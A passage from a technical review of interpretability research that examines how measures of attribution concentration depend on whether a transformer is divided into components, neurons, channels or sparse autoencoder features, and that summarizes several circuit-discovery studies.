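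Entropy divided by its maximum, log N, follows neither rule. It is 0.92 for the four heads, 0.97 after the equal split, and 0.35 when one part of each head holds all of that head's attribution.

### Units with different numbers of parts

The results for fractions and for the Gini coefficient depend on every unit being split into the same number of parts. If two units contribute 0.9 and 0.1 of the credit, the larger one alone accounts for 90 percent, so n90 is 1 out of 2 units and the Gini coefficient is 0.4. Splitting only the larger unit into nine equal parts gives ten units of 0.1 each. n90 is then 9 out of 10 and the Gini coefficient is zero, so the credit looks less concentrated by every measure. Halving only the smaller unit instead makes the credit look more concentrated by the fraction and the Gini coefficient, because n90 falls to 1 out of 3 and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.57.

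Transformer components split unevenly in this way. In the smallest GPT-2, an MLP block has 48 times as many neurons as a head has channels, so MLP blocks are 8 percent of the components, but their neurons are 80 percent of the finer units (neurons and head channels). Suppose 90 percent of the credit for a prediction is divided equally among the twelve MLP blocks, and the other 10 percent equally among the 144 heads. Then n90 is 12 out of 156 components, or 8 percent. If credit is equal inside every component, splitting raises n90 to 36,864 out of 46,080 units, or 80 percent, and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.82 to 0.10. If a single neuron in each block has all of that block's credit, n90 stays at 12, which is now 0.03 percent of the units. The component scores are the same in both cases, so from them alone, the finer fraction could be anywhere from 0.03 to 80 percent.

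In the invented scores, as in real ones, the units with the most parts tend to rank high. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks were about 4 percent of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41 percent of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the circuits that integrated gradients selected. These circuit shares count selected units rather than credit, but they suggest that a large unit usually splits into many parts. The uneven division alone can then raise the fraction of units needed.

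### Contributions of both signs

The rule that splitting a unit never lowers the count can fail when some parts contribute negatively. Suppose four units contribute 1 each. The net total is 4, and reaching 90 percent of it takes all four units, so n90 is 4. Splitting one of them into parts of +5 and −4 leaves the net total at 4, but the +5 part alone exceeds that total, so n90 falls to 1. The absolute total rises from 4 to 12.

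The proof fails because it requires a unit to contribute at least as much as any of its parts, and the unit at 1 contains a part at 5. The rule also fails with other totals. If the parts are +500 and −499, the count measured against the sum of positive contributions also falls from 4 to 1, and the count measured against the sum of absolute contributions falls from 4 to 2.

The ceiling on the net count still holds whatever the signs, because it only requires that the parts of the chosen units add up to what those units contributed. So if every unit splits into the same number of parts and the net total is positive, the net n90 still cannot rise as a fraction of all units.

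The absolute count has no such guarantee, because splitting units can increase the absolute sum on which the count is based. If three units contribute 10, 0 and 0, the first accounts for the whole absolute sum, so the absolute count is 1 out of 3. If the 10 is then split into 10 and 0, and each of the zeros into +100 and −100, the absolute count rises to 4 out of 6. All four of the counted parts come from units that had appeared to contribute nothing.

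This bears on the heavy cancellation that Oskin measured among neurons and channels. Any cancellation between neurons of the same block or channels of the same head disappears when the analysis counts whole blocks. Absolute counts at the two granularities are therefore measured against different totals, and a difference between them reflects changes in both concentration and how much cancellation is visible.

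### Which divisions are refinements

Neurons refine an MLP block under any score that is linear in the block's output. Attribution patching is an example. Let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to the block's output, and let Δaᵢ be the change in neuron i's activation between the two inputs. The neuron writes along a fixed vector vᵢ, so its own gradient is vᵢ · g, and

Σᵢ Δaᵢ (vᵢ · g) = (Σᵢ Δaᵢ vᵢ) · g = ΔMLP · g

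The left side is the sum of the neurons' credits and the right side is the block's credit. Any bias drops out because it is the same on both inputs. The same algebra works for the channels of a head, for RelP with its modified gradient, and for direct contributions to a logit. For direct contributions, if the model has a bias, it has to count as an additional unit.

With integrated gradients, the neurons' credits add up exactly to the block's when the line runs through the token embeddings, as in Li and Subramani's version, because the neurons and the block use the same averaged gradient. When the line runs through the activations, the sum is exact only if all of the block's neurons move along it together. If each neuron moves separately while the others keep their original values, the credits may not add up to the block's.

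Activation patching effects for individual units generally do not add up to the effect for the whole block either. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a quantity, and the metric equals that quantity up to a maximum of 1. Removing either neuron changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, but removing both lowers the metric by 1. If the metric needed both neurons to be active, each would get full credit, and their sum would be twice the block's credit. The remaining units can also compensate for a removed one, and this self-repair is why Oskin's removals had only about half the effect that the contributions predicted.

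Most of these inequalities therefore don't apply to circuit sizes measured by ablation, but one does. Keeping an MLP block is the same as keeping all its neurons, and replacing the block's output with its mean is the same as replacing every neuron's activation with its mean. A faithful circuit of n components, each with m parts, is thus also a faithful circuit of mn parts, so the smallest faithful circuit of parts has at most mn of them. A search that ranks parts by attribution may still miss it. There is no matching lower limit, because a few neurons can be faithful on their own, while keeping the blocks that contain them also keeps neurons that work against the behavior.

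Some scores measure how strongly a method keeps a unit rather than how much the unit contributes. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for finding circuits. One of its methods, IBCircuit, learns such scores as a mask over units by rewarding both task performance and sparsity. The library scores heads and their channels separately, and the values for a head's channels need not add up to the value for the head.

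Learned features refine a block's output only when the bias and the reconstruction error are included, because all of these terms together add up to the original vector. Liu and Deng (2026) note in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that setting one feature's activation to zero subtracts exactly that feature's term from the residual stream at that layer. However, the error can have the opposite sign to the features, and then the rule for counts no longer applies.

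If the dictionary's reconstruction error is left out, the features no longer account for each block's full contribution, and n90 can fall. Suppose three blocks contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that n90 is 3. One feature might recover all of the first block's contribution, while other features recover only 0.04 of the second block's 0.3 and 0.01 of the third's 0.2. Measured against the features' total of 0.55, n90 is 1. It falls even though every contribution is positive, because the features miss most of what the second and third blocks contribute.

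Some apparent refinements split only some of the coarser units. Li and Subramani's neuron-level graph splits the MLP blocks into neurons but omits everything else, including attention heads and channels. By contrast, Oskin's 46,080 neurons and channels split all 156 of the model's components, though unevenly.

### Two divisions of the same block

In a refinement, every small unit belongs to exactly one large unit. Neurons and learned features each refine an MLP block, but neither refines the other. A feature's direction may combine the output vectors of many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many features. Going from neurons to features is a change of basis, which writes the same vector as a different sum.

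Switching between neurons and MLP output coordinates is a simpler change of basis. Both split the MLP block into smaller units, and Seth and colleagues offer both under the name "neuron". They use output coordinates by default, partly because these take less compute, so a "neuron-level" circuit from their library may contain no neurons in the usual sense.

A grid with a row for each neuron and a column for each output coordinate refines both divisions of the block's total. Each cell holds what that neuron contributes through that coordinate, so each row adds up to a neuron's contribution and each column to a coordinate's. In the smallest GPT-2, the grid has 3,072 × 768 cells, or about 2.4 million. For the same block total, n90 is 1 for neurons and 692 for coordinates if all the credit is spread evenly along one row, but 2,765 for neurons and 1 for coordinates if it is all spread evenly down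 one column.

The result is arbitrary in a stronger sense for output coordinates. A coordinate's contribution is its entry in the block's output times the matching entry of the gradient. Suppose both vectors are (1, 1), so each coordinate contributes 1. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees and both vectors become (√2, 0), so one coordinate contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing. With 768 coordinates, one rotation puts the whole contribution into a single coordinate and another shares it equally among all of them, so n90 for the same prediction can be 1 or 692. The model behaves the same under either rotation, so there is no reason to prefer either count. Neurons can't be rotated this way because of the nonlinearity.

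Arora and colleagues compared the two divisions on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using integrated gradients for both. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even though a block has more neurons than output coordinates. Fewer neurons were enough because their scores had a wider spread and more outliers.

Pieces of a vector can have the same length and still contribute very differently, depending on their direction. Liu and Deng selected features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose directions pointed toward a coherent group of tokens. They paired each with a feature of matched size from the same layer that was active at the same position. Removing a selected feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing its partner changed that logit by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. The comparison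 favors the selected features because it uses the logit of their own top token, but it still shows that the results depend heavily on which directions an analysis uses to divide a vector.

Attribution can look more concentrated in either neurons or features. If two neurons always act together, a dictionary can represent their joint output with a single feature, so attribution looks sparser across features. If one neuron produces the effect but no feature points along its output vector, several features have to combine to reproduce it, so attribution looks sparser across neurons. Which case is more common depends on the model, the task and the dictionary, and has to be determined by experiment.

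The same is true of two dictionaries of different widths, since the features of the wider one need not add up to those of the narrower one. Arora and colleagues tried dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer in Gemma-2-2B and found no significant difference in circuit size.

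## From attention heads and MLP blocks to single neurons

Many of the early circuits consisted of attention heads. Li and Subramani describe the best-known one, for indirect object identification in the smallest GPT-2, as attention-only. They also cite a later finding that 78 percent of the heads in the same kind of circuit in GPT-2 Medium are also used for a second task, about colored objects.

Researchers still find very small circuits of heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found that three to six heads were necessary for induction in every model studied, up to 7 billion parameters. In induction, a model continues a repeated sequence (after A B and a second A, it predicts B). In a separate test on a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads, removing four heads cut accuracy at recalling a code word from about 96 to 20 percent, while removing four others from the same layer had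 no effect. Xu searched only among heads, so circuits found this way look small partly because they cannot include MLP blocks.

A transformer has far more neurons than attention heads or MLP blocks. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They report results for attention and neurons separately because they expect typical effect sizes to differ between the two. They also report a conjecture that attribution patching works less well on coarse units, because replacing a whole layer is a bigger change and makes the linear approximation less accurate. If so, part of any difference between components and neurons comes from the attribution method.

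### The same tasks in components and in neurons

Li and Subramani compared the two granularities on the same tasks and models. They used Qwen3 4B and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions.

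For each task, they scored every unit on 1,000 prompts, once with integrated gradients and once with RelP. The top 10 percent of units on a prompt form that prompt's circuit. The units in at least half of these circuits form the task circuit, which they tested on 200 new prompts.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
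| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. Most of the circuit stays the same from prompt to prompt when the units are components, but almost all of it changes when they are neurons. Stricter definitions of the task circuit lower reuse for both kinds of unit. Under integrated gradients, components that appear on every prompt still make up 38.5 percent of the average prompt's circuit, while neuron reuse is effectively zero once a neuron must appear on 85 percent of prompts to count as part of the task circuit.

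Necessity is the extra drop in accuracy from setting the task circuit to zero, compared with zeroing a random set of the same size and type, divided by the original accuracy. Neuron circuits contain hundreds to thousands of neurons, out of at least 229,376, and removing them reduces the model's accuracy by about half on average. The few neurons that recur are therefore important, though necessity varies widely and is low for Boolean logic and for the neuron circuits of indirect object identification.

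The necessity of component circuits is harder to interpret, at least in Gemma. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. The two blocks outside it are too few to form a random comparison set of the same size and type.

The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when one of the other five tasks' circuits is removed. A gap near zero, as for components under integrated gradients, means that removing the task's own circuit hurts its accuracy no more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific, although their gap shrinks to 18.1 points under integrated gradients when each prompt's circuit contains 30 percent of the neurons. Mean ablation gives the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

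### Why component circuits look alike

The size of MLP blocks explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and a prompt's circuit has room for 24. The MLP blocks tend to outrank the attention heads, so nearly every task's circuit ends up with nearly the same blocks. In the two Gemma models, the overlap between two tasks' circuits ranges from 0.62 to 1.00 under integrated gradients, with identical circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification.

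Each of these blocks contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing a neuron. Most pairs of tasks share few neurons. In all five models, the overlap between two tasks' neuron circuits is at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, where it is 0.35 to 0.56.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the six component circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends heavily to whatever the task is about, such as the digits in addition and the names in indirect object identification.

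Even components that appear in only one of two tasks' circuits are rarely specific to that task. Removing them usually hurts other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition is the exception, since its exclusive components account for 95 percent of accuracy on addition but only 25 percent on other tasks.

The two attribution methods produce neuron circuits that differ even more than their component circuits do. For the same task, the neuron circuits overlap by only 0.16. Neurons still show low reuse and a large specificity gap under both methods. The contrast between components and neurons is therefore better established than which units belong to any particular circuit.

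Besides using finer units than the other graph, the neuron graph leaves out the attention heads. This may explain why removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification leaves accuracy unchanged, since Kramár and colleagues describe that task as mainly involving attention heads.

### Concentration on one prompt and over a task

These results don't measure concentration directly, because the circuits contain a fixed percentage of units. A prompt's circuit has 10 percent of the neurons whether attribution is concentrated in five of them or spread across all of them. But low reuse affects how concentrated a task's attribution looks when researchers pool many prompts.

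Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons, and ten of them share all the credit equally on each of 100 prompts. On any one prompt, n90, the smallest number of neurons that together receive 90 percent of the credit, is 9. If the same ten neurons receive the credit on every prompt, n90 is also 9 for the average credit over all prompts. If a different ten receive it on each prompt, 1,000 neurons have equal average credit and n90 for the average is 900. In that case, 90 percent of the credit goes to 0.09 percent of the neurons on each prompt, but to 9 percent of them when averaged over all prompts.

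Entropy separates these two kinds of spread exactly. If no contribution is negative and every prompt has the same weight,

H(average shares) = average of H(shares on one prompt) + D

where D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the shares differ between prompts. In effective numbers, the spread over the task is the typical spread on one prompt multiplied by a factor between 1 and the number of prompts. In the example that factor is 1 when the neurons stay the same and 100 when they always change.

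Li and Subramani's reuse figures imply a minimum for the share of the model's units that a task's prompts use between them. Neuron reuse is 3.9 percent, so the other 96.1 percent of a prompt's circuit consists of neurons that appear on fewer than half of the prompts. Each of these neurons fills a place in the circuit on fewer than half of the prompts, so filling those places on every prompt takes at least twice as many neurons as there are places. Each prompt's circuit contains 10 percent of the model's neurons, so the prompts together must use at least 19.6 percent. The same calculation for components, with a reuse of 88.6 percent, gives a minimum of 11.1 percent. The true figure for neurons is probably well above the minimum, which assumes that every neuron in the 96.1 percent appears on almost half of the prompts.

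One objection is that most neurons in the top 10 percent may hardly matter. If a prediction depends on 100 neurons, the other 20,000 or more in the circuit could change at random while the important ones stay the same. Li and Subramani's circuit sizes for Gemma 2 2B allow a partial check. The top 1 percent of neurons on a prompt is about 2,400, and the top 10 percent is about 24,000. If the lower-ranked neurons recurred across prompts as reliably as the highest-ranked ones, the task circuit would be ten times larger at the 10 percent cut-off. It grew only 2.4 times for addition, from 348 neurons to 851, and between 4.7 and 9 times for the other tasks.

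The highest-ranked neurons are therefore somewhat more stable, so filler explains part of the low reuse, but not most of it. Even with the top 1 percent, the task circuit could cover at most 15 percent of a prompt's circuit for addition, and at most 32 percent for CopyColors, the task with the largest circuit.

Averaging signed scores across prompts also makes a task look more concentrated, because a neuron's scores cancel out if it helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of the estimate on each pair of prompts before averaging.

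### The same test with sparse autoencoder features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features as units. They used publicly released SAEs for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, with 425,984 features in all.

| Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100% by task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
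| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average size of a task circuit | – | 2,242 | 226 |

Features are about as specific as neurons, and most of the difference in average reuse comes from addition, where reuse is 4 percent for neurons and 41 percent for features. Wider SAEs, with about 65,000 features per layer, did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks Li and Subramani tried.

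The feature circuits are ten times smaller, but the selection rule builds in much of that difference. A feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the original and the counterfactual input, which leaves 10,700 to 31,100 features per prompt. Li and Subramani kept the top 10 percent of those, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, compared with about 24,000 neurons. So each prompt's circuit was already 8 to 22 times smaller before they looked for the units that recur. It is more informative that removing this smaller set did about as much damage as removing the neuron circuit. (On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons and of features about equally sparse.)

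Li and Subramani held the SAEs' reconstruction error fixed during these ablations. On the task prompts, that error accounted for 6 to 53 percent of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer, and ablating features could not remove it.

A task circuit can miss the features that matter on each prompt, most clearly in indirect object identification. Removing the 256 features that recur on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Removing each prompt's own top 10 percent of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary by example.

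### Counting heads or their channels

Attention heads can also be split into channels. Oskin counted direct contributions in the GPT-2-style model twice, first treating each attention channel as a unit and then each whole head. Each MLP neuron was a separate unit in both counts.

| Attention counted by | Median n90, net | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | 53 | 27% |
| Head | 24 | 45% |

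Merging 64 channels into a head adds up their contributions, so heads rank higher than individual channels and fewer units are needed to reach 90 percent of the same net total. Merging also makes attention appear more important, although the model's computation is identical.

Splitting heads into channels unexpectedly raises the fraction of units needed, from 0.06 percent of 37,008 units to 0.12 percent of 46,080. The finer division therefore looks less concentrated by both count and fraction, which is possible because only the heads are split.

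The count can stay low even if a head's contribution is spread evenly across its channels, so the modest rise from 24 to 53 is not evidence that a few channels account for most of that contribution. Supporting contributions in this model add up to about twenty-one times the net, so when a head is split into many small channels, other supporting neurons can take its place in the ranking.

Seth and colleagues compared circuits made of components with circuits made of finer units for indirect object identification in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 528 components. They kept 70 percent of the units in each circuit, so the comparison does not measure concentration. The finer circuit's performance depended more on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, both circuits recovered the full behavior when the units left out took their values from the counterfactual input. When those units were set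 to zero, the score fell to 0.35 for components and 0.24 for finer units. With plain attribution patching, the corresponding scores were 0.22 and −0.35, so the finer circuit favored the wrong name.

The reported total of 1,179,648 finer units is also much larger than the number of neurons and channels in the model. The total would equal the reported figure if each MLP block contributed 8,192 neurons and each head contributed 2,048 output coordinates instead of 64 channels. In that case, 89 percent of the units are coordinates of head outputs, whose axes are as arbitrary as those of MLP outputs.

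### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

The methods so far score units at one granularity at a time. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, search at several levels at once. They give a mask m between 0 and 1 to every attention block (all the heads of a layer), MLP block, head, channel, neuron and MLP output coordinate. The mask mixes the unit's activation on the original input with its activation on a counterfactual one:

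activation = m × original + (1 − m) × counterfactual

Training then adjusts all masks together to minimize

(1 − λ) × (divergence from the full model + task penalty) + λ × size

The divergence compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's. The task penalty applies when the right answer does not beat the wrong one by a set margin. The size term is the expected number of masks that stay on, rescaled at each level. After training, Haider and colleagues round the masks to 0 or 1 and switch off everything inside any block or head whose mask is 0.

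They tested the method on the smallest GPT-2 with three tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing the year a war ended so that it falls after the year the war began. The table gives the number of units that stayed on.

| Unit | In the model | Indirect object | Pronoun | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 12 | 6 (50%) | 10 (83%) | 5 (42%) |
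| MLP blocks | 12 | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) | 6 (50%) |
| Heads | 144 | 34 (24%) | 32 (22%) | 9 (6%) |
| Channels | 9,216 | 1,421 (15%) | 1,246 (14%) | 439 (5%) |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 9,735 (26%) | 3,291 (9%) | 3,366 (9%) |
| MLP output coordinates | 9,216 | 3,699 (40%) | 1,261 (14%) | 1,506 (16%) |

The circuits were still correct on 96 to 99 percent of test examples. All three tasks look more concentrated in neurons than in MLP blocks when measured by the fraction of units used, but far less concentrated when measured by count, because the circuits contain thousands of neurons rather than three or six blocks.

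Much of the compression at the neuron level comes from removing whole MLP blocks. For indirect object identification, this eliminates half of the neurons, and 53 percent of the neurons in the remaining blocks survive. For the other two tasks, 36 and 18 percent of the neurons in the remaining blocks survive. In the remaining attention heads, between 61 and 76 percent of the channels survive. These tasks therefore seem to use a smaller share of the neurons in an MLP block than of the channels in a head.

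However, the objective favors some kinds of circuit over others. Because Haider and colleagues rescale the size term at each level, switching off one MLP block counts for about as much as switching off 3,072 single neurons, which encourages the removal of whole blocks. A unit with the same activation on the original and counterfactual inputs can be removed without penalty. Because one set of masks has to work for 150 to 200 training prompts, a neuron that matters on only a few of them is also a likely candidate for removal.

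λ sets the balance between size and accuracy, so these counts are not minimum sizes. Haider and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 0.95, but found that GPT-2's task performance held up until 0.975. The small circuits also come at some cost in how closely they match the model. For indirect object identification, the divergence was 0.466, compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning, an earlier method that removes connections between components and kept all twelve MLP blocks. That comparison makes the earlier method look less sparse than it is, because a block counts as kept if even one of its connections survives.

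In Llama 3.1 8B, Haider and colleagues' pronoun circuit kept 5.5 percent of the heads, 59 percent of the MLP blocks and 19 percent of the neurons (more than 80,000). For single predictions, Oskin counts dozens or low hundreds of neurons, even in models with 7 billion parameters. The two results are compatible because Haider and colleagues look for one set of neurons that works at every position of every prompt in a task, while Oskin counts only the largest direct contributions to one token at one position.

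## Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

In 2024, the evidence suggested that a model's behavior depends on far fewer sparse autoencoder features than neurons. By 2026, experiments on larger models had found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of features. Much of the change came from what researchers counted as a neuron, and some from how they ranked neurons.

### The 2024 result in a small model

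Marks and colleagues studied Pythia-70M, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. In each layer, they trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They scored the features with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement, kept those above a threshold and set everything else to its mean. Fewer than 100 features preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Removing a few features eliminated the preference, but it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

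Marks and colleagues replaced the features of each vector with the vector's own coordinates, so their "neurons" are coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, not the hidden activations inside the MLP blocks. Their interpretability survey used the same definition, and raters gave random features an average of 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons 32.6.

The features also had a head start because most of them are inactive at any given moment. Going by the averages that Marks and colleagues report for each SAE, about 1,850 features are active on a typical token across the six layers. The vectors they reconstruct have 9,216 coordinates, nearly all of them nonzero. A feature that is inactive on both the original and the counterfactual input gets no credit, so the credit has about five times fewer places to go. That is a substantial advantage, but smaller than the gap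 between 100 and 1,500. (The feature circuits could also include error nodes, each of which holds a whole vector but counts as one node.)

The figure of 100 also fits some sentence types better than others. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like does"), a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

A better attribution method did not eliminate the difference in this model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test on three of the four sentence types, using the same SAEs but replacing integrated gradients with RelP. RelP found more faithful neuron circuits, but explaining half of the behavior still took roughly 1,500 neurons, while about 100 features explained most of it.

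### Counting hidden neurons instead

Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B and built separate circuits from seven kinds of unit. One kind was hidden neurons. Three were the coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and the other three were SAE features for those same vectors. The SAEs came from the public Llama Scope collection, and each had 32,768 features, eight for every dimension of the vector.

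The comparison that shows the hundredfold advantage of neurons over MLP output coordinates is the cleanest in the experiment. It uses the same model, sentences, attribution method (integrated gradients) and ablation for both kinds of unit, and both divide the same MLP blocks. Switching to hidden neurons also closed most of the gap to SAE features, though the circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller.

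Arora and colleagues attribute the fact that credit is usually concentrated in a few neurons, rather than a few output coordinates, to the special status that the nonlinearity gives neurons. The activation function can make one neuron respond strongly to plural subjects and stay near zero otherwise. An output coordinate is a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons in the block, and later components can use any direction in the residual stream as easily as a single coordinate. Aligning useful distinctions with neurons can therefore help during training, while aligning them with output coordinates has little benefit.

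Researchers call axes with this kind of special status a privileged basis. A neuron in a privileged basis can represent just one thing, but this isn't guaranteed, so researchers still have to find out by experiment how few neurons a task needs. Arora and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis, and the wider spread of the neurons' scores is consistent with it.

Neurons look more concentrated than output coordinates if one counts units, but less concentrated if one counts layers. The highest-scoring output coordinates are mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons are spread fairly evenly across the layers.

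Arora and colleagues also examined the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have". The neurons at the subject and the preposition after it are mostly in middle layers and tend to encode whether the noun is singular or plural. Those at the last word before the verb are in very late layers and tend to encode the form of the verb. The three highest scores are 0.52, 0.36 and 0.27, so no single neuron dominates. One neuron in layer 19 appears at three different words and counts as three nodes, so the 500-node circuit contains fewer than 500 distinct neurons.

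### Ranking neurons with RelP

Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP. About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP only slightly improved circuits made of MLP output features and did not improve those made of residual stream features.

Both methods ranked the same neurons, and the same test was used for both, so the small circuit must have existed already and integrated gradients failed to rank its members at the top. More generally, the size of a circuit found by ranking is an upper limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. If one kind of unit needs a larger circuit than another, the computation may be more spread out across those units, or the attribution method may just rank them badly. A better way to rank SAE features could therefore put them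 ahead of neurons again.

The choice of attribution method seems to matter less for coarse units. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on a benchmark whose circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. RelP and plain attribution patching both scored 0.08, while two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16.

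RelP brought hidden neurons level with features in Llama 3.1 8B, but it did not do the same for output coordinates in Pythia-70M. The choice of coordinates may not explain the whole 2024 result, because several other things also changed between the two experiments.

| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Units called neurons | Coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Hidden MLP activations |
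| SAE features per dimension | 64 | 8 |
| Attribution | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, then RelP |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half of the behavior | About 200 for nearly all of it |

Neither group tested hidden neurons in Pythia-70M. Llama also has gated MLPs, which Pythia lacks, and Arora and colleagues suggest that the gates may let a model represent more features while keeping few neurons active. The argument that the choice of coordinates is responsible rests on the comparison within Llama, where changing only the coordinates produced the hundredfold difference.

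### Unpaired sentences and other models

Templated sentences come with a natural counterfactual, but most text does not. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without counterfactual inputs, measuring each unit's activation from zero:

credit = a(x) × ∂m/∂a

The metric m was still the difference between the two verbs' logits. A neuron that responds equally to "The parents" and "The parent" gets no credit in the paired version but can get some here, which could spread the credit over more units. Even so, circuits made of neurons were considerably smaller than those made of the other kinds of unit, including SAE features, even with integrated gradients. RelP reduced the number of neurons further.

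The ordering also held when the units outside the circuit were set to zero instead of their means. This is a useful check because mean ablation on templated sentences gives each ablated neuron its average value for that position in the sentence. That preserves whatever the sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to supply what varies between them. Setting the neurons to zero removes the common part as well.

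In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of neurons were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and in Gemma-2-9B they were also much smaller. In both models, the neuron circuits were nearly as small as circuits of SAE features.

### How far the result extends

In the abstract of the conference version, Arora and colleagues make the broad claim that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. The evidence for this is good on subject-verb agreement, but there are several reasons to be careful about extending it to other behaviors.

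The benchmark tests a single two-way distinction, with the important words in fixed positions. Averaging scores over 300 such pairs favors units that do the same job in every sentence. On Li and Subramani's more varied tasks, few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, so a few hundred neurons may be enough for each prompt of a harder task, but the set may change between prompts.

The near-perfect scores also cover only part of the model. Attention heads are not nodes in the graph of neurons, so they keep running whichever neurons the researchers ablate. A faithfulness score of 0 is the result for a model with every neuron ablated but attention still running, so a score of 1 means that the circuit restores everything the MLP blocks contribute to the behavior. The score does not measure how many attention channels the behavior needs.

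Grammatical number may also be a favorable case because it is so common in text that a model can afford to devote neurons to it. Rarer concepts look different. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. They took the unit that best predicted each phrase and checked the passage where that unit was most active. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. If a prediction depends on recognizing such a phrase, one feature might do the work of many neurons. The subject-verb benchmark has no examples of this kind. (Transcoders and SAEs are different models, but both learn a large dictionary of rarely active features, which is what matters here.)

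A small circuit of neurons may also be hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range of activations. A neuron can therefore receive a large share of the attribution on one prompt and do something unrelated on another.

Arora and colleagues went beyond grammar in a second experiment, with 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose credit was at least 0.5 percent of the sum of the five highest logits. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's answer. For most of the 50 questions, changing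 a single neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

The count of 257 neurons cannot be compared with an n90, because together these neurons hold at least 128 percent of the total. The sum can exceed 100 percent because the same credit is counted in more than one layer. For example, a neuron in layer 4 gets credit for exciting a neuron in layer 20, which gets the same credit again. The experiment also did not measure faithfulness or count SAE features on the same questions. It shows that individual neurons can matter for multi-step recall, but not that the computation is as concentrated in neurons as in features.

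Whether neurons match features depends on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, features still have a slight advantage on paired sentences. Li and Subramani also used integrated gradients to find their smaller feature circuits.

### Dictionary width as a change of granularity

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. A wider dictionary divides the same vector more finely and often shows feature splitting, which Shi and colleagues describe as one feature of the network becoming several features of the dictionary.

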